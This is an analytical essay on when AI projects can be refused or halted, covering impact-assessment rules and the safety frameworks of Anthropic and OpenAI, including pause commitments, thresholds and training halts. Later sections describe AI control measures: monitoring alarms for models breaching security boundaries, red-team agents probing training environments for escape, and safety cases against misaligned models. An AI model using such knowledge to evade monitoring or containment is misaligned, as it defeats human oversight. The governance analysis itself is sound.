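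Endless mitigation is harder to recognise, because each round looks like progress. The auditor counts how many times each project has come back with amendments and checks whether they dealt with the original objection. One member of the West Midlands committee told Oswald and colleagues that the data lab's revisions did not necessarily address the problems the committee had raised. A limit of two rounds would force a decision, because the project would then pass or fail as it stands.

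To find pilots that never end, the auditor lists every pilot with its planned end date and current number of users, and checks the list against system logs and invoices. A pilot that has passed its end date, or has spread to the whole organisation, is a deployment that nobody approved. The simplest safeguard is to switch off access automatically on the planned date unless the decision-maker signs an extension.

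A refused project can return under a new name, so the auditor should search the register by purpose, data source and vendor instead of name, and check purchasing records for products that do the same job. Each new proposal should include a signed statement about earlier versions, so that hiding one counts as misconduct rather than an oversight.

The last sign is that nobody has ever refused anything. At the 2009 hearing, a member of Congress said that, according to Coast's own documents, it had approved all 356 proposals it received in five years, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Coast's chief executive disputed the figures and said that audits had overturned some approvals. If the figures were right, and if even one proposal in 50 deserved rejection, a board that could recognise the bad ones would have less than a one in a thousand chance of approving 356 in a row. A sound board could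 still approve everything if an earlier check removes the bad proposals, so the auditor should ask to see what that check rejected.

A more direct test is to submit a proposal that the committee ought to refuse, as the Government Accountability Office did with three review boards. One of them, Coast, approved it. That is strong evidence about Coast, but the office chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, so the result is weak evidence about review boards in general. An organisation can run the same test on itself by planting a project with a known fatal flaw, such as a target that nobody can measure. It should warn the committee that such tests happen, without saying when.

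### Guarding against refusing everything

A committee that rejects every project is as useless as one that approves every project. An auditor can use the same test to detect a committee that rejects everything, by planting a sound proposal and checking whether it passes.

For numerical limits, the organisation can calculate in advance how often a good system would fail. In the hospital's pilot, an alert no better than the chart has less than a 3 percent chance of passing, while one as good as the vendor claims has about a 98 percent chance. But an alert that misses 25 percent of patients, which would be a real improvement on the chart, would pass only about half the time. If the hospital would want such an alert, it should plan a longer pilot, because 300 patients are too few.

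A default of "no" can also hide laziness, because a committee can reject a project by never discussing it. The register should separate refusals with reasons from those caused by a missed deadline, and the decision-maker should have to explain the missed deadlines. Someone should also recheck the calculations before any refusal is recorded, because an error could make a good model look weak. The coding error in the police violence project had the opposite effect, making a weak model look better than it was.

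Finally, someone should revisit a sample of refusals after a year or two and find out what happened elsewhere. If other hospitals have adopted the alert and independent studies show that fewer of their patients die, the hospital should reopen the case and ask whether its limits were too strict.

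## Impact-assessment rules and the option of not deploying

An organisation that writes its own evaluation procedure can choose which results would rule out a system, but many organisations, especially public ones, must also follow impact-assessment rules written by others. An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects on people, usually made before anyone uses it. Whether a rule can lead to a refusal depends on when it applies, whether it requires comparing the system with having none, whether any result rules the system out, and who can act on that result. Most of the rules below allow an organisation to decide against a system, but hardly any specify a finding that would require it to do so.

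### US environmental law and the no-action alternative

Many later impact-assessment laws are modeled on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. Under NEPA, a US federal agency must write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway. From 1978, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required agencies to include a "no action" alternative in each statement.

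"No action" meant continuing with the existing plan if an agency was revising one already in operation, and not going ahead if the project was new. If other people would predictably react to the agency's inaction, the agency had to count the effects of their reaction too. An evaluator of an AI system could likewise ask whether staff who are refused an official tool will start using an unapproved one.

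Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies had to study the no-action alternative but never had to choose it. The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Supreme Court held that NEPA allows unwise decisions as long as they are informed. Once the Forest Service had done the required study, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if it meant losing the area's entire mule deer herd.

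NEPA still stopped projects, or at least delayed them, because opponents could sue over an inadequate study and a court could set the approval aside until the agency redid the study. That route is now narrower. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to reverse a lower court that had set aside the approval of a railway in Utah, and repeated that NEPA is purely procedural. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that courts must now defer substantially to agencies, which need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A court also does not always have to suspend an approval while the agency repairs an unlawful study, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. A commentary from Columbia Law School leaves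 open whether the Court clarified the old standards or announced new ones.

The regulations are also gone. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order they were based on. The Council on Environmental Quality then withdrew them, and finalized the withdrawal a year later in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now follow their own procedures, many of which are non-binding guidance. Venable (2026), a law firm, considers such guidance more vulnerable to a change of administration.

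Agencies must still consider a no-action alternative because Congress wrote it into the statute in 2023. The statute explicitly requires them to analyse any "negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action", but it covers the benefits of not acting only indirectly, as harms the project would have done. It also limits the alternatives to those that meet the "purpose and need" of the proposal, so an agency that defines its purpose narrowly can exclude nearly everything except the project it already wanted. A benefits office that defined its need as "an AI fraud detector" would exclude the clerk's simple rule in the same way.

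### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has one of the best-known assessment rules for automated decisions. It covers systems that make or support official decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department should complete an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It must also publish the final results. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification, which gives the department another chance to stop.

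The assessment is well timed, though not quite early enough. Teams must state on the form whether their project is in "design" or "implementation", and there is no option for a team still deciding whether to automate.

The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) do cover the option of not deploying. One question is whether the department considered non-automated processes. If it did, it must explain why it preferred automation, and there is no follow-up for a department that preferred something else. Another question is what would happen if the department did not deploy the system. Like the NEPA wording, the listed answers describe losses from not acting: the department could not deliver the service at all, or the service would be slow, too expensive, of lower quality or short of its targets. A department can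 write its own answer under "other", but no listed answer allows for people being served just as well, or better, without the system.

The form asks whether clients, auditors or the media have raised problems with the existing service, which helps to describe current practice, but none of the answers about alternatives can end a project. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified part of this weakness when it found that the directive "does not properly consider justifications for automation".

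The result comes from a score. The form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (steps to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, sets the impact level:

- **Level I:** 0 to 25 percent, little or no impact
- **Level II:** 26 to 50 percent, moderate impact
- **Level III:** 51 to 75 percent, high impact
- **Level IV:** 76 to 100 percent, very high impact

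The tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score if the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a department plans a system that scores 132 of the 169 risk points, or 78 percent. Reaching 80 percent on mitigation takes 62 of the 77 points. The table shows what happens if the department gets 61 points, and what happens if it finds one more:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
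|---|---|---|
| Mitigation score | 79% | 81% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 132, or 19.8 points |
| Final risk score | 132 ÷ 169 = 78% | 112.2 ÷ 169 = 66% |
| Impact level | IV | III |
| Experts who review the system | At least two | At least one |
| Who approves its use | Treasury Board | Deputy head of the department |

If the 15 percent meant percentage points, the final score would be 63 percent, which is also level III. Any system with a raw score between 76 and about 88 percent can drop a level in this way.

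The last row matters most because one extra mitigation point moves the decision from people outside the department that wants the system to someone inside it. The Treasury Board is a committee of government ministers, while a deputy head is the department's top official. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Treasury Board approval for level IV, and the amendments drafted in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept that requirement.

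Mitigation should count for something, since safeguards make a system less dangerous, but a department could score zero for consultation on this form and still earn the full deduction. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so other measures can be enough on their own.

The risk score is also flawed because it adds unlike things together. The questions about the decision and its effects on people are worth at most 60 points, 36 percent of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of those questions would be at level II unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere, for example because its data are sensitive or its algorithm is secret. Most dangerous systems would probably score those extra points, but irreversible harm to people cannot put a system at level III on its own.

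Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, however, the rule treats an unknown risk as low. If the builder had to prove that the system was safe, an unknown answer to a risk question would get the highest score.

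In Canada, ministers or a deputy head can withhold approval for a system, but no risk score bars a department from using it. Even a system with all 169 risk points and no mitigation would only need ministers' approval and a longer list of safeguards.

### Data protection assessments in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closer to requiring an assessment that can stop a project. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, assess the risks, and set out how it will address them.

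The necessity test partly compares an AI system with having no system. If the benefits office could find as many frauds with a written rule that uses less personal data, it would struggle to show that it needed the AI tool. But the test concerns the use of data, so a tool that uses little personal data and makes terrible decisions could do well on it.

If the risk would remain high after the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, and can take another six in complex cases. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it gives written advice and can ban it.

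This procedure has a definite trigger, a pause before any harm occurs, and an outsider with the power to refuse. Its weak point is that the organisation decides whether the trigger applies. An organisation that writes that its safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" has no duty to consult anyone. The organisations that most need an outside opinion can therefore avoid one, unless someone complains or the authority later inspects the assessment.

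### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds a second assessment, of effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but also to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must do the assessment before deploying certain systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, immigration and policing. The European Parliament wanted every organisation deploying a high-risk system to do one, but negotiators narrowed the requirement.

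The Act set its rules on these systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a wider plan to simplify digital regulation.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) sets out what the assessment must contain. The organisation must describe how, why and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and how the organisation will reduce the risks. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The organisation does not have to compare using the system with having no system, and no result obliges it to decide against deployment.

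In the same article, published in the European Journal of Law and Technology, Gill-Pedro argues that public bodies can still use the assessment to reject a system. A public body might worry that a company would sue it for rejecting a system that meets every requirement of the Act. According to the Act's opening recital, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. If that covered a town council's decision not to use a product, public bodies would have to justify every refusal under EU law.

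Gill-Pedro's answer depends on a distinction from EU trade law. A country that sets its own rules for how companies make a product obstructs trade, because they have to make different versions for different countries. But in the 1993 *Keck* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules about how shops sell products, called "selling arrangements", don't count as obstacles if they apply to all traders and affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro puts a public body's decision not to deploy a system in the same category. A company has an interest in selling its system, but no right to make anyone use it. In the article's example, a Swedish university that decides to serve more vegetarian meals does not have to consult meat producers.

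If this is right, a company could not use EU law to challenge the refusal, whether by appealing to the free movement of goods or to its freedom to do business. The public body could assess a system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or assess one the article does not cover, and it would not have to weigh the EU's aim of promoting AI. A regulator that orders a certified system off the market is in a harder position, because it has to justify interfering with the company's right to sell.

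The argument has limits, some of which Gill-Pedro states. A public body can't reject a system because it is foreign, and public bodies that coordinated their refusals to protect local companies might break the law. A complete ban would be a different matter from one body's choice. The courts have not yet tested the analogy. Procurement law could also be an obstacle, since a council that has opened a public tender may have to justify cancelling it, which is another reason to finish the assessment before inviting bids.

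### Frameworks that ask whether to proceed

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, includes two decisions about whether to proceed with a system. After studying the system's setting and likely effects, a team should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. Once it has test results, the team decides again whether development or deployment should proceed. If the risks are unacceptable, NIST advises stopping until the organisation can manage them. NIST also tells organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems", but lists this under ways to manage risk, not under the decision to proceed.

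On paper, NIST's framework is better than Canada's form because deciding not to proceed is an ordinary outcome at two separate points. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A company could follow every step, find a high risk, and still proceed by setting its tolerance just above that risk.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets binding rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on rights. An official then accepts the risk in writing. The memo gave agencies a year to put these practices in place, and they must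 stop using a system that does not comply.

That last requirement is a stopping rule, but it applies only to missing safeguards. An agency still complies if it completes the assessment, learns that the system will do a lot of harm for little benefit, and finds an official willing to accept the risk. The memo's 2024 predecessor was stricter. Agencies were to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and were not to use a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

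An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the requirements for a particular system, including the assessment itself, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, which should discourage careless waivers. But the memo makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives them a professional interest in the use of systems they can exempt.

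The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its own assessment method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. The 2022 proposal behind it includes the questionnaire item described earlier, on whether the team will evaluate if building the system is the right approach. The adopted method keeps this idea in its first stage, an analysis of the risks in context, which is meant to help an organisation decide whether AI is an appropriate solution at all. HUDERIA is guidance, so no one has to use it or act on the result.

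Some national templates ask more plainly whether to use a system at all. The *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire* from New Zealand's data.govt.nz asks how using the algorithm would differ from the status quo and whether it is "the best solution for the issue". The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) rightly places this decision before implementation. The team describes the system's purpose and why it is necessary, then its effects on fundamental rights and sustainability, and then assesses "whether or not to use the AI system". But accuracy and bias come later, so a team that discovers a serious bias would need a second chance to decide against using the system.

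### Do assessments presuppose deployment?

Critics of impact assessments often object that they take deployment for granted and examine only how to go about it. Set side by side, the rules give this objection a good deal of support:

| Rule | When it applies | Comparison with no system | Finding that means "no" | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Before a major federal action | Required | None | The agency. Courts, if the study is inadequate |
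| Canada's directive | At the start of design and before production | Asked about, with no consequence | None | The deputy head at level III, ministers at level IV |
| GDPR | Before high-risk use of personal data | Partial, through the necessity test | High remaining risk means "stop and consult" | The data protection authority |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Before deployment of listed systems | Not required | None | The organisation deploying the system |
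| NIST framework | Throughout, by choice | Suggested | Unacceptable risk, as the organisation defines it | The organisation |
| M-25-21 | Before and during use | Not specified | Missing safeguards | The agency, whose AI chief can waive them |
| HUDERIA | Before and during use, by choice | Asked about | None | The organisation |

The rules' stated aims also favor deployment. Canada's directive aims to ensure that departments' systems "are deployed in a manner that reduces risks", and the AI Act aims in part to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. A form written for such a purpose will naturally contain more questions about safeguards than about alternatives.

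The objection goes too far if it means that assessments can't lead to refusal. NIST's two decision points and the Dutch template show that a form can include the option not to proceed without much difficulty. Gill-Pedro's argument suggests that EU public bodies already have the legal freedom to choose it. Most of the rules lack a result that counts as "no", but a regulator could add one without abandoning assessment.

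Other problems are harder to fix with a better form. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that assessors construct "impacts" as measurable stand-ins for harm. If the people who build the system choose the stand-ins, they can score well while the harm continues. For example, an agency could count the claimants who appealed a decision and miss those who were too frightened or confused to appeal. Metcalf and colleagues propose letting the people affected help decide what to measure, which gives those people influence but not necessarily a veto.

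In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that assessment depends on a company's cooperation because only its staff know the system well, and that compliance departments tend to turn open questions into paperwork that protects the company. He still favours assessments because, even if they change few projects at first, regulators can learn from the documents how companies make these decisions and write better rules later. That is a good reason to require assessments, but people harmed by current systems would have to wait a long time for those rules.

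### Deterrence without a formal refusal

Supporters can reply that an assessment can be useful without the power to refuse a project. A team that has to describe a bad idea in writing, knowing that others will read it, may drop the idea before anyone has to reject it.

A little direct evidence suggests that filling in an impact-assessment form changes people's minds. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked 38 university students to play the staff of a company with a lifelike AI video agent. Teams of three or four completed one of three forms: Canada's, Microsoft's, or that of the US government's council of chief information officers. On a five-point scale, the students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Half changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect.

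These are small shifts, measured in one 80-minute class with no control group. The students had no budget, launch date or boss. Being more concerned also doesn't mean they would cancel a project, and many of their new ideas were about how to reduce the harm. The study's more useful finding is that students picked up concerns from the form they used. Five students listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who used the US government form raised the effect on children, which only that form asked about. If forms direct attention this strongly, leaving out a serious question about not deploying probably makes people less likely to consider that option.

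NEPA provides evidence of deterrence on a larger scale. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court described agencies so wary of lawsuits that they took ever more time and wrote ever longer statements. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in the majority opinion that fewer projects were finished or even started. So a purely procedural rule can stop projects. But delay and legal costs stop projects that are slow, expensive or short of patient investors, whether or not they would do harm, and a cheap AI tool from a large vendor would easily survive them.

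Documented cases in which an assessment ended an AI project are hard to find, and the nearest ones involved more than filling in a form. The advisory committee that objected to the British project to predict violent offenders had accuracy figures to judge it by. In 2023, Amsterdam dropped a tool for flagging welfare applications after bias tests, outside review and a live pilot. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city had adjusted the model to remove one bias, but the pilot revealed others. In both cases the outcome rested largely on measured results, and someone in authority was prepared to act on them.

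Canada requires departments to complete an impact-assessment form at the start of a system's design, but they only have to publish the final assessment, before the system goes into production. If a team abandons a project after the first assessment, there need not be any public record of it, so the published assessments can't show how many bad ideas the form has stopped.

The government could publish the design-stage assessments too, including those for projects that departments later dropped, with the reasons for dropping them. It could also change the form to give unknown risks the highest score instead of the lowest, and add "people would be served as well or better" to the listed consequences of not deploying. A department that ticked that box should have to stop the project unless a minister overruled it in writing.

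## When AI companies' safety frameworks require them to stop

Impact-assessment rules seldom specify a finding that would stop a system from being built or deployed, but the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies often do. In these frameworks, companies say in advance what they will do if tests show that a model has become dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but not everyday harms like false accusations of fraud. They are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

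### From a test result to a halt

A framework turns a test result into a duty in three steps:

1. The company describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection.
2. It lists the safeguards that a model at that level needs.
3. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops developing it, deploying it, or both.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. If a model crossed this threshold while its filters were still easy to get around, a framework with all three steps would require the company to stop until it had better filters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes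 halt conditions of this kind in the company policies it compares.

A stop under these frameworks is nearly always temporary, because the reason for it is a missing safeguard that the company can then build. None of the steps compares having the model with not having it, and a critic who objects to the model's purpose can't use the framework to stop it.

A temporary stop could still become indefinite if nobody knew how to build the required safeguard. Williams and Freund cite a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky says that the highest security standards, such as level 5 on RAND's scale, are not currently possible. A company that had promised to stop until it met such a standard would have a strong reason to change the promise. Anthropic changed its promises after concluding that the drawbacks of keeping some of them on its own would be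 too great.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out ascending AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

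The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it so that the company could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

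Anthropic also made the thresholds less definite. From October 2024, instead of relying on tests specified in advance, it had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasonably objected that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new dangers. But outsiders can check a fixed test result much more easily than a general argument.

By early 2026, Anthropic itself was finding it hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's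 safety policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

Version 3.0 also dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that users, thieves, employees and the model itself will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and published reports, but not a halt.

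Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy doesn't specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that they don't. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether development and deployment go ahead.

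Later versions have not restored the commitment. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, changed how Anthropic decides whether AI has automated AI research, among other things.

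### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.4, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists three situations in which rivals' conduct affects what the company must do:

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
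| Rivals have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" |
| One rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could match it at similar or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

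A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which it can do in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and look likely to keep accelerating. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power together produced a ninefold increase in an ordinary year, a doubled rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one.

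Version 3.4 makes it harder to cross the threshold in the second way. If human research slowed down and AI tools compensated just enough to keep overall progress steady, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have collapsed without the tools. Anthropic reasons that steady progress does not show the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. As a result, Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without any duty to delay.

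Anthropic's two promises to delay also leave a large gap. It has to delay if it is far ahead, and if all its close rivals are careful, it has to match their caution. But if even one close rival is careless, it has no duty to delay, although that may well be the most dangerous situation. It can also carry on by default when it can't tell which situation it is in, which it expects to happen often because it can't see inside other companies.

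Neither promise applies to a model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate research. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise. Version 3.4 says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision to the people running the company at the time.

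### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic justifies dropping the commitment with a version of the argument that someone else will build the system anyway. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. The careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if the company had continued. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

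The argument depends on how much a pause would change what rivals do. Suppose the careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 10, for a total of about 12. If the company pauses and its rivals don't change, the total falls to 10. A pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from rivals' models above 12 points, for example because they lose access to the company's safety research or because nobody else sets a better example. That is possible, but Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of how much a pause would raise that risk.

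Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem. Suppose the rivals' share would rise to 13 if everyone ignored the pause, and fall to 6 if governments or other companies responded. Pausing would then be the safer choice if the chance of a response were above one in seven.

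Every developer can also make this argument about itself. If each company believes it is more careful than the rest, each has a reason to continue and can truthfully point out that the others are continuing too. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but object to how Anthropic responded. They argue that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding new reports. If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. They also object that Anthropic still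 sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old thresholds had already given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic be honest rather than keep a promise on paper that it would probably have broken.

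They are right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep gives false assurance. But Anthropic gave up more than it had to. Its argument is about falling far behind, which a pause of a few weeks would hardly cause. It could have promised to pause briefly at each threshold, explain why publicly, and invite rivals to do the same, committing to a longer pause only if they agreed.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, but neither body has to apply a limit on the total risk.

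### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 under its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to stop developing any model that reached the "Critical" threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI treated that uncertainty as enough to trigger its duty to stop, without proof that Astra was that dangerous, which put the burden of proof on the developer.

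The halt that followed was partial. OpenAI first said it would slow down work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and a significant number of other tasks had to wait until they met the new standard.

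This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Security incidents involving OpenAI's models came before both this pause and another in September.

During the August pause, OpenAI tested and strengthened the environments in which it trains models and extended its monitoring. Under the new monitoring rules, if the system reports that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is an improvement on most company procedures, which let work continue while people investigate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

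OpenAI was less precise about what would end the hold on its largest training run. It wanted to do smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not publish a test that the evidence had to pass, so outsiders cannot judge whether the run restarted too soon.

They may not know whether the large run held since August has restarted. In late October, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after the September pause. OpenAI had barred internet access during training, set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The report does not mention the large run, and there seems to be no public statement about when it resumed or on what evidence. In August OpenAI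 had asked for evidence that its models were aligned, but what it described in October was mostly evidence that it could contain them. Containment limits what a misaligned model can do but doesn't show that the model is aligned.

Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

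The August pause is limited evidence about Anthropic's argument. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and remained one of the leading developers, so a company can pause briefly without losing its position. But its closest rival did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A month later the heads of both companies agreed that AI development needed to slow down, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described putting this into practice as harder than agreeing to it.

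### A dissent report and a veto

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out guidelines that would make stopping a regular part of training. It argues that OpenAI should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

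The procedure appears in detail in an account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to respond.
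3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run the problem affects.

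The senior leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them and expected to revise them.

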